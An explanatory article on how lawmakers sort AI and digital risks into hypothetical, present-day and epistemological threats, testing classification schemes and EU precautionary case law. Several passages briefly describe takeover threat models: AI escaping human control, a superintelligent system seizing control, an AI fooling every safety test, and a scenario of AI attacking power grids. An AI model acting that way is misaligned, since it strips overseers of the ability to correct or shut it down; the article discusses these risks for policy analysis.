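# Sorting AI and digital risks into hypothetical, present-day and epistemological threats, and how the sorting sets priorities for law-making

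## The three kinds of threat and who sorts them

Lawmakers and legal scholars often sort the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and digital technology into groups before deciding what to legislate on. A common division separates hypothetical threats, which would need technology or conditions that do not yet exist or that nobody has shown to be possible, from present-day threats, which current technology already causes or plainly can cause. Some writers add epistemological threats, which damage people's ability to know what is true or limit what anyone can find out about a system and its risks. Some use the division to argue that legislatures should deal with present-day harms first and leave speculative ones for later. Others reply that leaving them is itself a policy choice with its own drawbacks.

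### Risk, harm, hazard and time horizon

A harm is damage to someone or something, such as a lost job, a stolen identity or a death. A hazard is a source of possible harm. A frayed electric cable is a hazard even if nobody touches it. A risk is the prospect of harm. In *Typology of Risks and Threats Caused by Digitalization*, Gaivoronskaya, Mamychev and colleagues (2020) describe risk in the usual way, by the size of the bad outcome and its probability. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss, which is the same for a 1% chance of losing $1 million and a certain loss of $10,000. They look very different to a legislature, because the certain loss produces victims, complaints and court files, while the 1% chance will most likely produce none of these, though it could produce a disaster.

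A risk typology sorts risks into classes by a stated rule, which need not involve time. Gaivoronskaya and colleagues review one scheme that sorts digital threats by who suffers (the whole economy, social institutions, industries, firms or individual citizens) and another that sorts them by sphere (social instability, gaps between countries, man-made disasters, the environment and national security).

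Time horizon means either how far ahead people expect a harm or how far ahead a decision-maker looks. The two can differ, since a minister who faces an election in two years may give little thought to a harm that engineers expect in twenty.

### The three classes

Gaivoronskaya and colleagues, who work in law and political science at universities in Vladivostok and Kharkiv, use all three labels in an article published in a supplement to a Brazilian journal of tourism studies. They divide the threats of digitalization into "hypothetical, justifiable, and epistemological". By "justifiable" they mean urgent threats that are obvious at the existing level of technology, so "present-day" is a plainer name for them. Other writers use only two labels. Ri (2024), in *Эволюция искусственного интеллекта* ("The evolution of artificial intelligence"), writes of "real" and "hypothetical" social threats.

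Loss of human control over an AI system is the standard example of a hypothetical threat. Soriano Arnanz (2023), in *La inteligencia artificial y otros riesgos catastróficos o existenciales*, describes the fear that a system will improve itself until people can no longer understand, predict or block what it does, and will then endanger humanity on purpose or by mistake. Gaivoronskaya and colleagues class a conflict between humanity and "strong AI", meaning autonomous AI comparable to human intelligence, as a hypothetical threat, along with the question of whether AI systems should have legal rights. But they list people losing control of military computer systems as a present-day threat. Loss of control can therefore belong to either class, depending on the system.

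Biased hiring software is a present-day threat because it requires only existing technology. Soriano Arnanz, an administrative lawyer at the University of Valencia, asks the reader to imagine a large company that replaces its personnel department with one program that has learned to reject women. Even prejudiced human recruiters hire and promote some women, but a single program that handles every application repeats its bias each time, and the disadvantage grows. Alex Hanna, a researcher on AI and labour, and the linguist Emily Bender go further in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They count routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care among the harms that AI already causes.

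One epistemological threat is that forged recordings make genuine ones deniable. Suppose a journalist obtains a true recording of a minister accepting a bribe. Once convincing forgeries are cheap and common, the minister can call the recording a fake instead of having to explain it away, even if nobody has ever forged a recording of this minister. Most listeners have no quick way to check. Hanna and Bender describe a similar effect in writing, where trustworthy sources become harder to find, and harder to trust once found, as more synthetic text circulates.

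Hypothetical and present-day threats differ in timing, and a hypothetical threat can become a present-day one as technology advances. Epistemological threats are defined by what they damage, which is knowledge. Forged recordings are a present-day example, while an AI system able to fool every safety test its makers could devise would be a future one. A risk can therefore belong to the epistemological class and to one of the time-based classes at once, and a legislator who treats the three classes as mutually exclusive will count some risks twice or leave them without a responsible committee.

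The label "epistemological" also has more than one meaning. It can refer to damage to what the public can know, or to a limit on what even experts can know. The law professor Lawrence Lessig describes such a limit in Harvard Law School's *We don't know what the risks are*, where he says that nobody knows how to control the risks of AI, or whether anyone can. Gaivoronskaya and colleagues use the label for threats to the theories on which law rests, such as state sovereignty and legal personhood.

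### How the division became a public dispute

AI researchers were already sorting risks by time in January 2015, with little disagreement. They did so in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks to humanity's survival. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge reported in its *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that the signatories on 11 January included over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers. The total number of signatories later passed 11,000. They called for research and did not demand legislation. The letter's central sentence was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

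The attached document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), listed short-term and long-term priorities separately. The short-term list covered unemployment and inequality, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, and engineering methods for making AI systems reliable. The long-term list concerned systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark justified long-term work by comparing it to home insurance, where a modest premium makes sense as long as the chance of a fire is not negligible. They also warned against confident dismissals, citing the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933.

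Russell and colleagues treated the two lists as connected. Verification, which means proving that a system has the properties its designers intended, appears on both, and they expected methods developed for near-term systems to help with more powerful ones. The insurance comparison supports only modest spending on research and doesn't show how much of a legislature's limited time the distant risk deserves. Funding followed quickly. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, reported that the entrepreneur Elon Musk, one of the signatories, announced $10 million for research grants on 15 January.

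In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems (Goudarzi, 2023). In May, Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter objected in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* that a focus on "long-term imagined risks" does a disservice to people the technology affects today.

Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi counted more than 350 signatories at its release, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the leading AI companies, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's best-known scientists. Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, also signed.

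The statement does not rank extinction against other AI risks. Its short preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) described as more than twice as long as the statement, acknowledged "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI" and explained that the statement was published because the most severe ones are difficult to speak about. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, director Dan Hendrycks said that governments should confront the risk to human existence while also dealing with immediate problems such as misinformation. Many readers nevertheless took the phrase "global priority" as a bid for limited attention.

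Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, arguing that other AI risks were as important and "much more urgent". They accepted that AI might one day escape control, but objected that most signatories seemed to expect this only after some unpredictable scientific advance, whereas people could already reduce the harms of existing systems. They also distrusted the executives who had signed, because those executives stood to gain power from the rules they proposed.

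Hanna and Bender were much harsher, calling a machine that destroys humanity a fantasy. *Scientific American* printed their article in February 2024 under the title "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". They described language models as unable to reason, which now looks wrong, but their list of existing harms does not depend on that claim.

Extinction talk also had critics inside the industry. Mollman (2023), in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction*, reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called such debates an "absurd use of our time". In an editorial that June, excerpted in the AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, *Nature*'s editors worried that visions of an all-powerful machine spur nations to race to build it, which helps technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them.

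Writers who defended attention to long-term risks responded over the summer. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that *Nature*'s editors had ignored the consequences of being wrong. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued for discussing doomsday risks and present harms together.

Much of this quarrel depends on the claim that attention to one class of risk crowds out attention to another. Neither Lazar and colleagues nor Hanna and Bender measured this effect. Campaigners have since tried both addressing the risks together and focusing on one class. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter on "both present harms and emerging threats", with three proposals for US policy. In September 2025 the institute returned to the most extreme risks and called for a prohibition on developing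 superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. That statement has more than 134,000 signatures.

### Who does the sorting, and what depends on it

Legislators sort threats when they write definitions. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, as Soriano Arnanz reports, the US Congress defined existential risks as those that could cause human extinction, and catastrophic risks as those that could seriously damage or set back civilisation worldwide. Congress sorted these risks by severity, regardless of when they might occur, so a sufficiently destructive asteroid would qualify whether it struck next year or in 500 years.

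Advisers and scholars sort threats before legislators do, when they draw up the lists from which legislators choose. Regulators sort them again after a law passes, when they choose which complaints to investigate. Company executives and campaigners have no formal part in this sorting, but the events of 2023 showed how much they can influence the lists. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a research group on the social effects of AI, told *Nature* that industry letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

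All of these people have to make value judgements when they sort threats. Ukhanov (2022), in *Anticipatory Law Regulations Concept Influenced by Risks and Threats of Digitalization*, argues that no phenomenon is objectively a "threat" or a "risk". Whoever draws up a list already has in mind a future to aim for and something to protect, such as order, the state or the individual. Automation that threatens a worker's job, for example, may save an employer money. This is a reason to ask who wrote a list, but some lists are still better than others, because evidence bears on how likely a harm is and how much damage it would do.

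The labels themselves influence the debate, because calling a danger hypothetical is also a common way to oppose any law on it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article arguing that the instinct to legislate is often stronger than the case for it, cites the policy writer Adam Thierer's complaint about policy driven by "fear of hypothetical worst-case scenarios". A sceptic of this kind may also want fewer new laws on present-day harms.

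The sorting mostly affects where time, money and staff go. A parliament can debate and amend only so many bills in a session, and a bill that misses its place may wait years for another. Budgets for research and new agencies are also limited. Enforcement staff are easy to forget, but a duty in a statute changes little if the regulator has nobody to inspect the companies it covers. In its coverage of the 2023 statement, the magazine Undark made the general point that money and attention are finite.

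Gaivoronskaya and colleagues rate the risk from present-day threats as high and the risk from hypothetical threats as low or medium for now, and conclude that lawmakers can postpone dealing with the hypothetical ones. They give figures for present-day threats, such as the 294,000 computer-related crimes registered in Russia in 2019, a rise of 70%. They define risk by probability and size, but give neither for hypothetical threats. Their rating may be right, but it is a judgement, and they made it in 2020, before the AI systems that set off the later dispute.

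### The steps in order

A legislature that wants to set priorities in this way has a series of decisions to make:

1. Choose what to sort (technologies, hazards or harms) and state the test that separates future from present.
2. Compare that test with the ones courts already use to tell a real risk from a hypothetical one.
3. Decide where threats to knowledge belong, given that they have no fixed place in time.
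4. Decide whether present-day harms should come first.
5. Estimate what it would cost to leave long-horizon threats out.
6. Write the resulting order into statutes, with duties, dates and funds.
7. Sort again when the evidence changes.

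## Choosing what to sort and the test that separates future from present

A legislature that wants to separate future threats from present ones must first decide what counts as one item on its list. Topics such as "cyberattacks" and "deepfakes" usually include some things that have already happened and others that may never happen. The legislature then needs a test for whether an item is a present or future threat. Several tests are available, and some of the threats that lawmakers discuss most are classified differently depending on which one is used.

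### Splitting a topic into parts

Disaster planners divide a risk into three components, and *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) applies the same division to AI. The first is the hazard, including its size and often its probability. The second is exposure, meaning the people and things the hazard could reach. The third is vulnerability, meaning how easily the hazard would harm them. For a volcano, the hazard is an eruption, the exposure is the towns nearby, and the vulnerability depends on things like shelters and evacuation plans. A risk exists only where all three are present, so a volcano with nobody and nothing near it poses no risk.

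AI systems can be risky for different reasons. Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products that people see online, do little damage to a typical user but reach almost everybody. Social robots for older people reach few users and mostly make harmless social mistakes, but those users may be easy to deceive. The EU's AI Act defines risk in the usual way, by probability and severity. Zanotti and colleagues consider that definition insufficient for reducing risk, because each component of risk allows a different kind of remedy.

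Suppose a parliamentary committee has "AI and cyberattacks" on its list. Its members could argue for a long time about the right class, since the phrase covers both a criminal who uses a chatbot to write a virus and a network of AI agents that brings down a national power grid. Zanotti and colleagues do not work through this case. They do mention malware written with a language model as a hazard, and antivirus software and spam filters as ways to reduce vulnerability. Applying their method to the whole topic gives the following:

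- Hazard: existing models can already write malicious code, so this hazard is present. The power-grid network is hypothetical. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, imagines something like it in a scenario for 2040, in which AI directs armies of hijacked household devices against power grids and telephone networks.
- Exposure: hospitals, banks and power companies already run much of the same software, so one flaw can expose all of them. This is present, and it was so before language models existed.
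- Vulnerability: many owners are slow to install security fixes, and some have no backup if their systems fail. This is present too.

Only one version of the hazard is hypothetical. A law that makes power companies install fixes faster or keep a manual backup would help against both today's criminals and the imagined network, so the committee can pass it without agreeing on when such a network might appear. The date matters much more for a law that restricts the hazard itself, such as a ban on AI models with certain hacking skills. That law has drawbacks from its first day, but its benefits depend on whether the dangerous system arrives.

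The method has limits when the hazard is unknown. Zanotti and colleagues point out that people use general-purpose AI systems for tasks the designers never anticipated, and that nobody can reduce a hazard before it has been specified. They suggest reducing exposure instead, by releasing a new system to a small group first and watching what happens. They also admit that a small trial could miss risks that appear only once millions of people use a system.

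A risk can also be split into stages. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates hazard, event and consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Each can have a different date, since the abilities may exist years before anyone misuses them. The same abilities are also useful in medical research. A committee that lists only "biological weapons" has not specified which of the three stages it means.

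A usable item names the system, the harm and the people it would hurt. "AI in recruitment" is too vague to sort, but "software that rejects job applicants because of their sex" is specific enough.

### What existing catalogues record about time

A committee can start its list from an existing catalogue. The largest is the AI Risk Repository, run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and classified each by its cause (people or an AI system), whether the outcome is intentional, and its timing.

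"Timing" here means whether a risk occurs before or after developers put the system into use (deployment). Slattery and colleagues found that 62% of the risks they coded arise after deployment and 13% before it, while the other 25% span both stages or have no clear time. A hiring program that rejects women today counts as post-deployment, and so does an imaginary superintelligent system that escapes control in 2045 after its release. The category helps engineers decide when to run checks, but legislatures can't use it to separate present risks from future ones.

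The repository's other classification, by type of harm, also mixes present and future. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* puts cyberattacks and weapons development in the same subdomain, one of 24. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is, which they name as a limitation. Their catalogue is still valuable as a checklist, because the frameworks they reviewed cover 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, and a legislature that relied on one framework would probably miss most of them.

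The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Cambridge Taxonomy of Digital Technology Risks* (2025) is written for businesses and governments and covers digital technology more widely. It has six classes (financial, geopolitical, technology, environmental, social and governance), which contain 36 families and 139 types of risk. It groups risks by "causal similarity", and none of the three levels separates present risks from future ones, so things that firms are doing now appear beside long chains of speculation. "High labour displacement", in which companies expect to cut staff as AI takes over repetitive tasks, could show up in next year's accounts. A few entries later, the taxonomy lists a deflationary spiral, which would need several further things to go wrong. Unemployment would reduce spending, which would reduce wages and prices, which would reduce spending again.

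The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* sorts risks by calendar time, using a survey of more than 1,300 people about 33 risks. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came 30th for the next two years and fifth for the next ten, the largest rise of any risk. Misinformation and disinformation, a single entry, came second and fourth on the same two lists. Cyber insecurity was sixth on the two-year list, and lack of economic opportunity or unemployment was 13th. Frontier technologies, a separate entry from AI, rose from 33rd to 25th between the two lists.

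AI plays a part in misinformation and cyberattacks, both of which respondents placed near the top of the two-year list. Anyone who read only the AI entry would miss this and conclude that AI is a threat for the 2030s. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents may see AI's dangers either as distant or as part of other risks, such as armed conflict. The choice of item has probably affected the ranking at least as much as any belief about when the dangers will arrive.

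Respondents also chose the top risk for 2026 itself, and AI came eighth, with 4% choosing it. It ranked 30th for two years ahead and fifth for ten years ahead. The ranks probably vary this much because the questions differ, not because so many people think the danger will fade and then return. For 2026 the Forum counted how many people named each risk as the top one, while for the longer periods it compared severity scores. A small number of very worried respondents can lift a risk in the first kind of ranking and barely affect the second. These are also rankings of opinion, so a risk can rise simply because others fall. Respondents ranked geoeconomic confrontation, such as trade wars and sanctions, first at two years but 19th at ten. With no other changes, that would have moved every risk ranked second to 19th up one place.

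### Four meanings of "near-term" and "long-term"

People who do sort by time often have more than time in mind. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, collected the definitions that researchers on AI and society had given for the two labels. They found four separate dimensions:

- Capabilities: whether the issue involves current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether the effects on society are immediate or lie much further in the future.
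- Certainty: whether people understand the issue fairly well or are still speculating.
- Extremity: whether impacts of any size matter, or mainly very large ones.

Each dimension is a spectrum, and an author sometimes defines opposite labels by different dimensions. In a 2017 career guide, Miles Brundage called issues near-term if society was already "grappling with" them, and long-term if they arose mainly once AI was much more advanced. Under these definitions, a harm that today's AI will cause in twenty years is neither near-term nor long-term, because nobody is dealing with it yet and it doesn't depend on more advanced AI.

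Mixing the dimensions also leads people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never assumed it was close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and how feasible it was to work on the problem in advance. The same thing can happen in a legislative committee when a member votes against a bill because the danger is decades away, although the bill's sponsors claimed only that the danger would be severe and take decades to prepare for.

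Some issues are overlooked because they fit neither the "present" nor the "future" label. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention the lasting effects of systems already in use, such as gradual changes in what people expect to keep private, or biased decisions that make inequality permanent. They also mention the next five to ten years, a period too distant for people who study today's harms and too near for those who study superintelligence.

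They recommend saying which dimension one means and treating it as a matter of degree. This is easy for researchers but harder for legislators, because a company either has a legal duty or does not, so someone must choose a cut-off. A legislature can still follow half of the advice by naming the dimension and stating where the cut-off falls.

### Five tests

Legislators can draw that line in at least five ways. (Courts have developed their own tests for a similar purpose.)

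The simplest test is whether people expect the harm within a fixed period, such as two years. If they do, the threat is present-day. This test suits parliaments, which plan by budgets and terms of office, and it lets them compare the expected date of a harm with the time a law takes. If a harm is three years away and a statute needs four years to take effect, a legislature that starts now will be a year late.

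The weakness is that the date is a forecast. *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Lazar, 2025) lists several forecasts that went wrong. Cass Sunstein and Eli Pariser feared that the internet would trap people in echo chambers and filter bubbles, and later writers expected AI-generated content to destroy democratic institutions on its own, but events turned out to be more complicated. Forecasters have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. Lazar recalls that as late as mid-2022, many people thought real competence in language or the visual arts would require AI as general as human intelligence. Less than three years later, people were widely using models that could produce almost any content a talented person could.

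A second option is to ask whether existing technology can already cause the harm. Engineers can often settle this with a demonstration before anyone is hurt. But a demonstration can mislead, because an AI agent may complete a complicated task once on stage and fail most of the time in ordinary use. Lazar calls this the "capability-reliability gap". The test is also crude, because it counts a system as hypothetical whether it needs one small improvement or a scientific breakthrough.

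Lazar's "technological horizon" is a more generous version. It includes every possible world that people can understand reasonably well from what they now know about AI and about current social, political and economic institutions. Without knowledge of AI, people could imagine any machine they liked. They also need knowledge of institutions, or they would have to predict a whole future society before predicting what AI would do to it. Within the horizon, Lazar considers what dangers and opportunities would follow if plausible extensions of today's systems acquired a certain ability while institutions stayed roughly the same. He does not try to predict what will happen. For example, AI agents that act for people online would enter an economy in which a few large platform companies already have great power, so they would tend to concentrate that power further.

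Lazar also argues that "transformative AI", meaning AI that has unprecedented abilities and rapidly changes nearly every part of society, is within the horizon. He sees a real chance of it within a decade, and expects it to resemble existing systems in design and to come from the companies that now lead the field. This position is notable because he was one of the three critics who in 2023 treated loss of control as dependent on some unpredictable scientific advance. There is some tension in it, since he defines transformative AI partly by effects that are hard to anticipate in detail, while the horizon is supposed to contain what people can reasonably understand. He accepts that the subject is harder to pin down and that experts disagree about it. For a legislature, the horizon covers the threats it can usefully study and prepare for, a larger group than those existing systems can already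 carry out.

A third test is whether any harm is on record. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, provides the standard vocabulary. Its *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard has the same definition, except that the events "could plausibly lead" to such harm. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* leaves each country free to decide which incidents and hazards to address.

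Zanotti and colleagues use "hazard" to mean a source of possible harm, such as a program that can write malware, while the OECD uses it for something that has occurred, such as a near miss in which a self-driving car brakes just in time. According to techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*, the OECD's "serious AI hazard" category covers hazards that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. Regulators could use that category to record grave dangers before anyone is hurt.

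Requiring recorded harm keeps lawmakers from regulating imaginary threats, but it also favours harms that people notice and report. The victim of a fraud usually finds out, but a woman may never learn why a program rejected her for a job. The OECD's monitor collects AI incidents from public sources, so it is likely to miss harms that nobody publishes.

Another problem is that successful prevention leaves little harm on record. Lazar argues that biased algorithms have so far done less damage than the research literature gave reason to fear, because researchers exposed the bias early, proposed remedies and campaigned against the worst systems. His explanation is plausible, though he does not measure how much of the difference is due to those researchers. If he is right, a legislature that waited for a long list of victims would have concluded that the warnings were exaggerated.

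The fourth test is the strength of the causal evidence. A harm can be documented without anyone knowing whether AI caused it. A firm that buys an AI system and then dismisses 200 people might have dismissed them anyway because sales were falling. Requiring causal evidence keeps legislatures from regulating the wrong thing. Lazar gives the example of Shoshana Zuboff's warnings about targeted advertising. He thinks they relied too much on the claims of companies selling advertisements, when research had found that targeted advertising had modest effects at best.

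However, causal evidence takes years to gather, and some harms have too many causes for a clear answer. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of 86 academic works, concludes that AI risks to whole societies rarely have a single source and lists unclear responsibility as one contributing factor. A legislature that insisted on strong causal evidence would mostly deal with well-documented harms.

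Under the fifth test, probability, a threat is present-day if its chance of occurring is above some threshold. This is the only one of the five tests that produces a number, so a legislature can work out an expected loss and compare it with the expected loss from floods or epidemics. But the number is often missing. Kasirzadeh notes that data for estimates can be scarce or unreliable when a risk has no precedent. The probability also depends on the period considered. A disaster with a constant 1% annual chance has about a 10% chance of happening over ten years and 26% over thirty.

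### Eight threats under five tests

The table below applies the five tests to eight threats, using cut-offs that other people could reasonably set differently. "Date" means that the harm is likely to occur within two years. "Technology" means that existing systems can cause the harm or substantially help to cause it. "Record" means that at least one documented case fits the OECD's definition of an incident. "Cause" means that an experiment or a well-traced case shows that AI was responsible. "Probability" means that the harm has a better than even chance of occurring within ten years. Where a threat does not clearly pass a test, the entry is "future".

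The five tests form ten pairs, and the last column shows how many of those pairs give opposite answers for each threat.

| Threat | Date | Technology | Record | Cause | Probability | Disagreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | 0 |
| Voice-clone fraud | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | 0 |
| Invented court citations | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | 0 |
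| Wrong voting information | Present | Present | Future | Future | Present | 6 |
| AI-aided attacks on common software | Present | Present | Present | Future | Present | 4 |
| Help with biological weapons | Future | Present | Future | Future | Future | 4 |
| Mass job loss | Future | Future | Future | Future | Future | 0 |
| Loss of human control | Future | Future | Future | Future | Future | 0 |

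The first three threats are present-day under every test. Researchers can send a hiring program pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. Victims of voice-clone fraud can show a payment they made after a call from a familiar voice. Courts have penalised lawyers for filing precedents that a chatbot invented, and anyone can check whether a cited case exists.

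Wrong voting information produces the most disagreement. The harm occurs when somebody follows a chatbot's bad advice and loses their vote. Testers have caught chatbots giving wrong answers about voting rules, and with so many users, somebody has probably been misled. But a wrong answer is only a hazard in the OECD's sense until somebody loses a vote because of it. Well-documented cases are hard to find, partly because a voter who turns up on the wrong day is unlikely to report the chatbot.

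Attacks on common software fail only the causal test. AI companies have described break-ins in which the attackers used their models, so there is harm on record. Investigators can rarely show that the attackers would have failed without AI, since criminals were breaking into computers long before AI was available. Counting only attacks that hit thousands of organisations through a single flaw might also change the "record" entry to "future", which would raise the number of disagreeing pairs for this threat from four to six.

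The entry most open to dispute is "present" for biological weapons under the technology test. In its favour, Kasirzadeh cites a 2022 experiment in which Collaborations Pharmaceuticals examined whether AI built for drug discovery could help create toxic compounds similar to the nerve agent VX. VX is a chemical weapon, but Kasirzadeh thinks similar tools could substantially lower the technical barriers to biological ones. However, Chin wrote in September 2025 that there were still no credible claims of AI models suggesting previously unknown routes to a biological weapon. Both points can be true, because a model could help somebody make a known weapon without suggesting a new route. It is still uncertain whether that help is great enough to matter. If the entry were "future", all five tests would agree on this threat.

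Mass job loss here means that AI leaves at least a tenth of a country's workers without work. The tests agree that this is a future threat, but mainly because the item is so large. A single translator who loses work to a machine is a present-day case. Lazar treats the ability to reliably take over whole roles, not just tasks, as a mark of transformative AI, which he considers possible within a decade but not yet here. Loss of human control means that people can no longer correct or shut down AI systems that endanger society. How it is sorted also depends on the size of the item, since Gaivoronskaya and colleagues put a narrower item, loss of control over military computer systems, among present-day threats.

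The tests disagree about three of the eight threats, and in 14 of the 80 possible comparisons. They agree on the familiar cases at both ends and differ on those in the middle, where a committee most needs guidance. Six threats count as present-day if existing technology is enough, but only three do if the committee wants strong causal evidence. A lawmaker can therefore use a respectable test to justify either a short agenda or a long one.

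The cut-off also affects the sorting. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a disaster within ten years may be enough to justify a law. If a committee uses that threshold instead of an even chance, and decides that biological weapons, mass job loss and loss of control all exceed it, the tests give conflicting results for five threats instead of three, and in 24 comparisons instead of 14.

None of the five tests measures how bad the harm would be, which Prunkl and Whittlestone call extremity. Voice-clone fraud passes all five tests and help with biological weapons passes one, yet the worst biological attack would do far more damage than any fraudulent phone call. A committee that wants to use the table for more than sorting needs a separate column for severity.

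### Harms that build up gradually

All five tests work best on harms that happen at a particular moment, but some of the most serious harms may build up gradually. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. A decisive catastrophe is sudden, as when a superintelligent system seizes control. An accumulative catastrophe begins with smaller disruptions that each look manageable. Over time they weaken institutions, markets and trust, until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes a permanent collapse.

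Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect each other, to describe the process in four steps. First, something small goes wrong, such as an error in one AI model. Second, the effect spreads to other systems that rely on it. Third, it grows, either because later systems build on the error or because it feeds back on itself. Finally, the whole network reaches a tipping point and changes abruptly. In a political example of feedback, a government expands AI surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions each time.

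The 2040 scenario combines several such processes. Convincing forgeries make public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, surveillance spreads to democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. In Kasirzadeh's account, the danger comes from how these processes interact, though most of them would appear in a catalogue as ordinary social risks.

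The five tests do not clearly classify a threat like this. Its early stages are happening now and its final stage may be decades away, so it has no single date. Existing technology can cause the individual disruptions, but nobody has shown that it can cause the collapse. Records may list each disruption as a separate incident without showing the weakening that connects them. Causal evidence is especially hard to get because, under the theory, many causes act together. A committee that splits the process into pieces can label each piece a minor present-day harm and the collapse hypothetical, and may then give neither much attention.

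Kasirzadeh points out that climate change has the same structure, since individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total. Governments can limit that total because they can measure greenhouse gases in tonnes, but AI has no comparable unit. Kasirzadeh suggests that experts could set critical thresholds using risk assessments, historical precedents and continuous monitoring, but does not say where any threshold lies. This is a serious gap for legislators, who cannot write a limit into law without knowing what to measure.

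The scenario is also a thought experiment, which shows how a collapse could happen but not how likely it is. Societies repair damage, and Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, but the accumulative hypothesis assumes an overall decline. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* offers the hypothesis some support, concluding that large-scale AI risks tend to be cumulative rather than sudden. However, it reviews what academics have written and deliberately does not judge whether they are right.

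Legislators can still account for such harms without accepting the whole theory. Chin lists gradual and sudden loss of control separately, and a committee could do the same with other threats that come in both forms. The OECD's definitions also allow for a "series of events", so a regulator could open one file for a long-running pattern instead of one for each complaint. The useful information for these entries is the current level and whether it is rising or falling, for example the share of a country's hospitals that depend on a single AI supplier.

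## Legal tests for telling a real risk from a hypothetical one

Courts in Europe and the United States have separated real risks from hypothetical ones for decades, in disputes about food, wildlife, surveillance and nuclear power. A legislature can borrow their tests for AI, but judges developed them for different purposes. Courts use some tests to decide whether a government measure may stand and others to decide whether a particular person may sue, so a risk that is too hypothetical for one purpose can be real enough for another.

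### Antibiotics in animal feed

Under the precautionary principle, serious possible harm may justify action before the science is settled. The EU treaties make the principle a basis of environmental policy, and EU courts also apply it to human health. The leading case on its limits is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), which the Court of First Instance, now the General Court, decided in September 2002.

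For years farmers had added low doses of antibiotics to animal feed to make the animals grow faster on less food. Doctors used some of the same drugs, or close relatives of them, to treat infections in people. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people through the food chain. In December 1998 the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, banned four of these additives, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made.

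The evidence for the ban was incomplete (Segnana, 2002, *The Precautionary Principle*). Denmark had already banned virginiamycin because of a report from its veterinary laboratory, even though, according to the report, Danish doctors did not yet use the related human drugs and there was no acute threat. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the Danish data did not justify a ban, and that a full risk assessment was impossible without measuring how much resistance came from livestock. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats with new evidence of transfer. The committee dismissed the study as nothing new, but the Council still went ahead with the ban.

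Pfizer asked the court to annul the ban, arguing that the Council was pursuing an unrealistic "zero risk" and had put politics before science. The court agreed that zero risk is not a lawful aim, but it upheld the ban. It ruled that an authority needs adequate support from the best scientific data available at the time and may not take "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". The authority does not have to prove that the risk is real or how bad the harm would be, because a principle meant to prevent harm would be useless if authorities had to wait for the harm to happen.

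The court held that experts assess how likely and how serious the harm is, and politicians then decide how much risk society should accept. Judges intervene in the political decision only if it contains a manifest error. The Council could reject its own committee's advice, provided it gave reasons of at least the same scientific quality. Segnana approves of this division because scientists have no democratic mandate to decide which risks society should accept.

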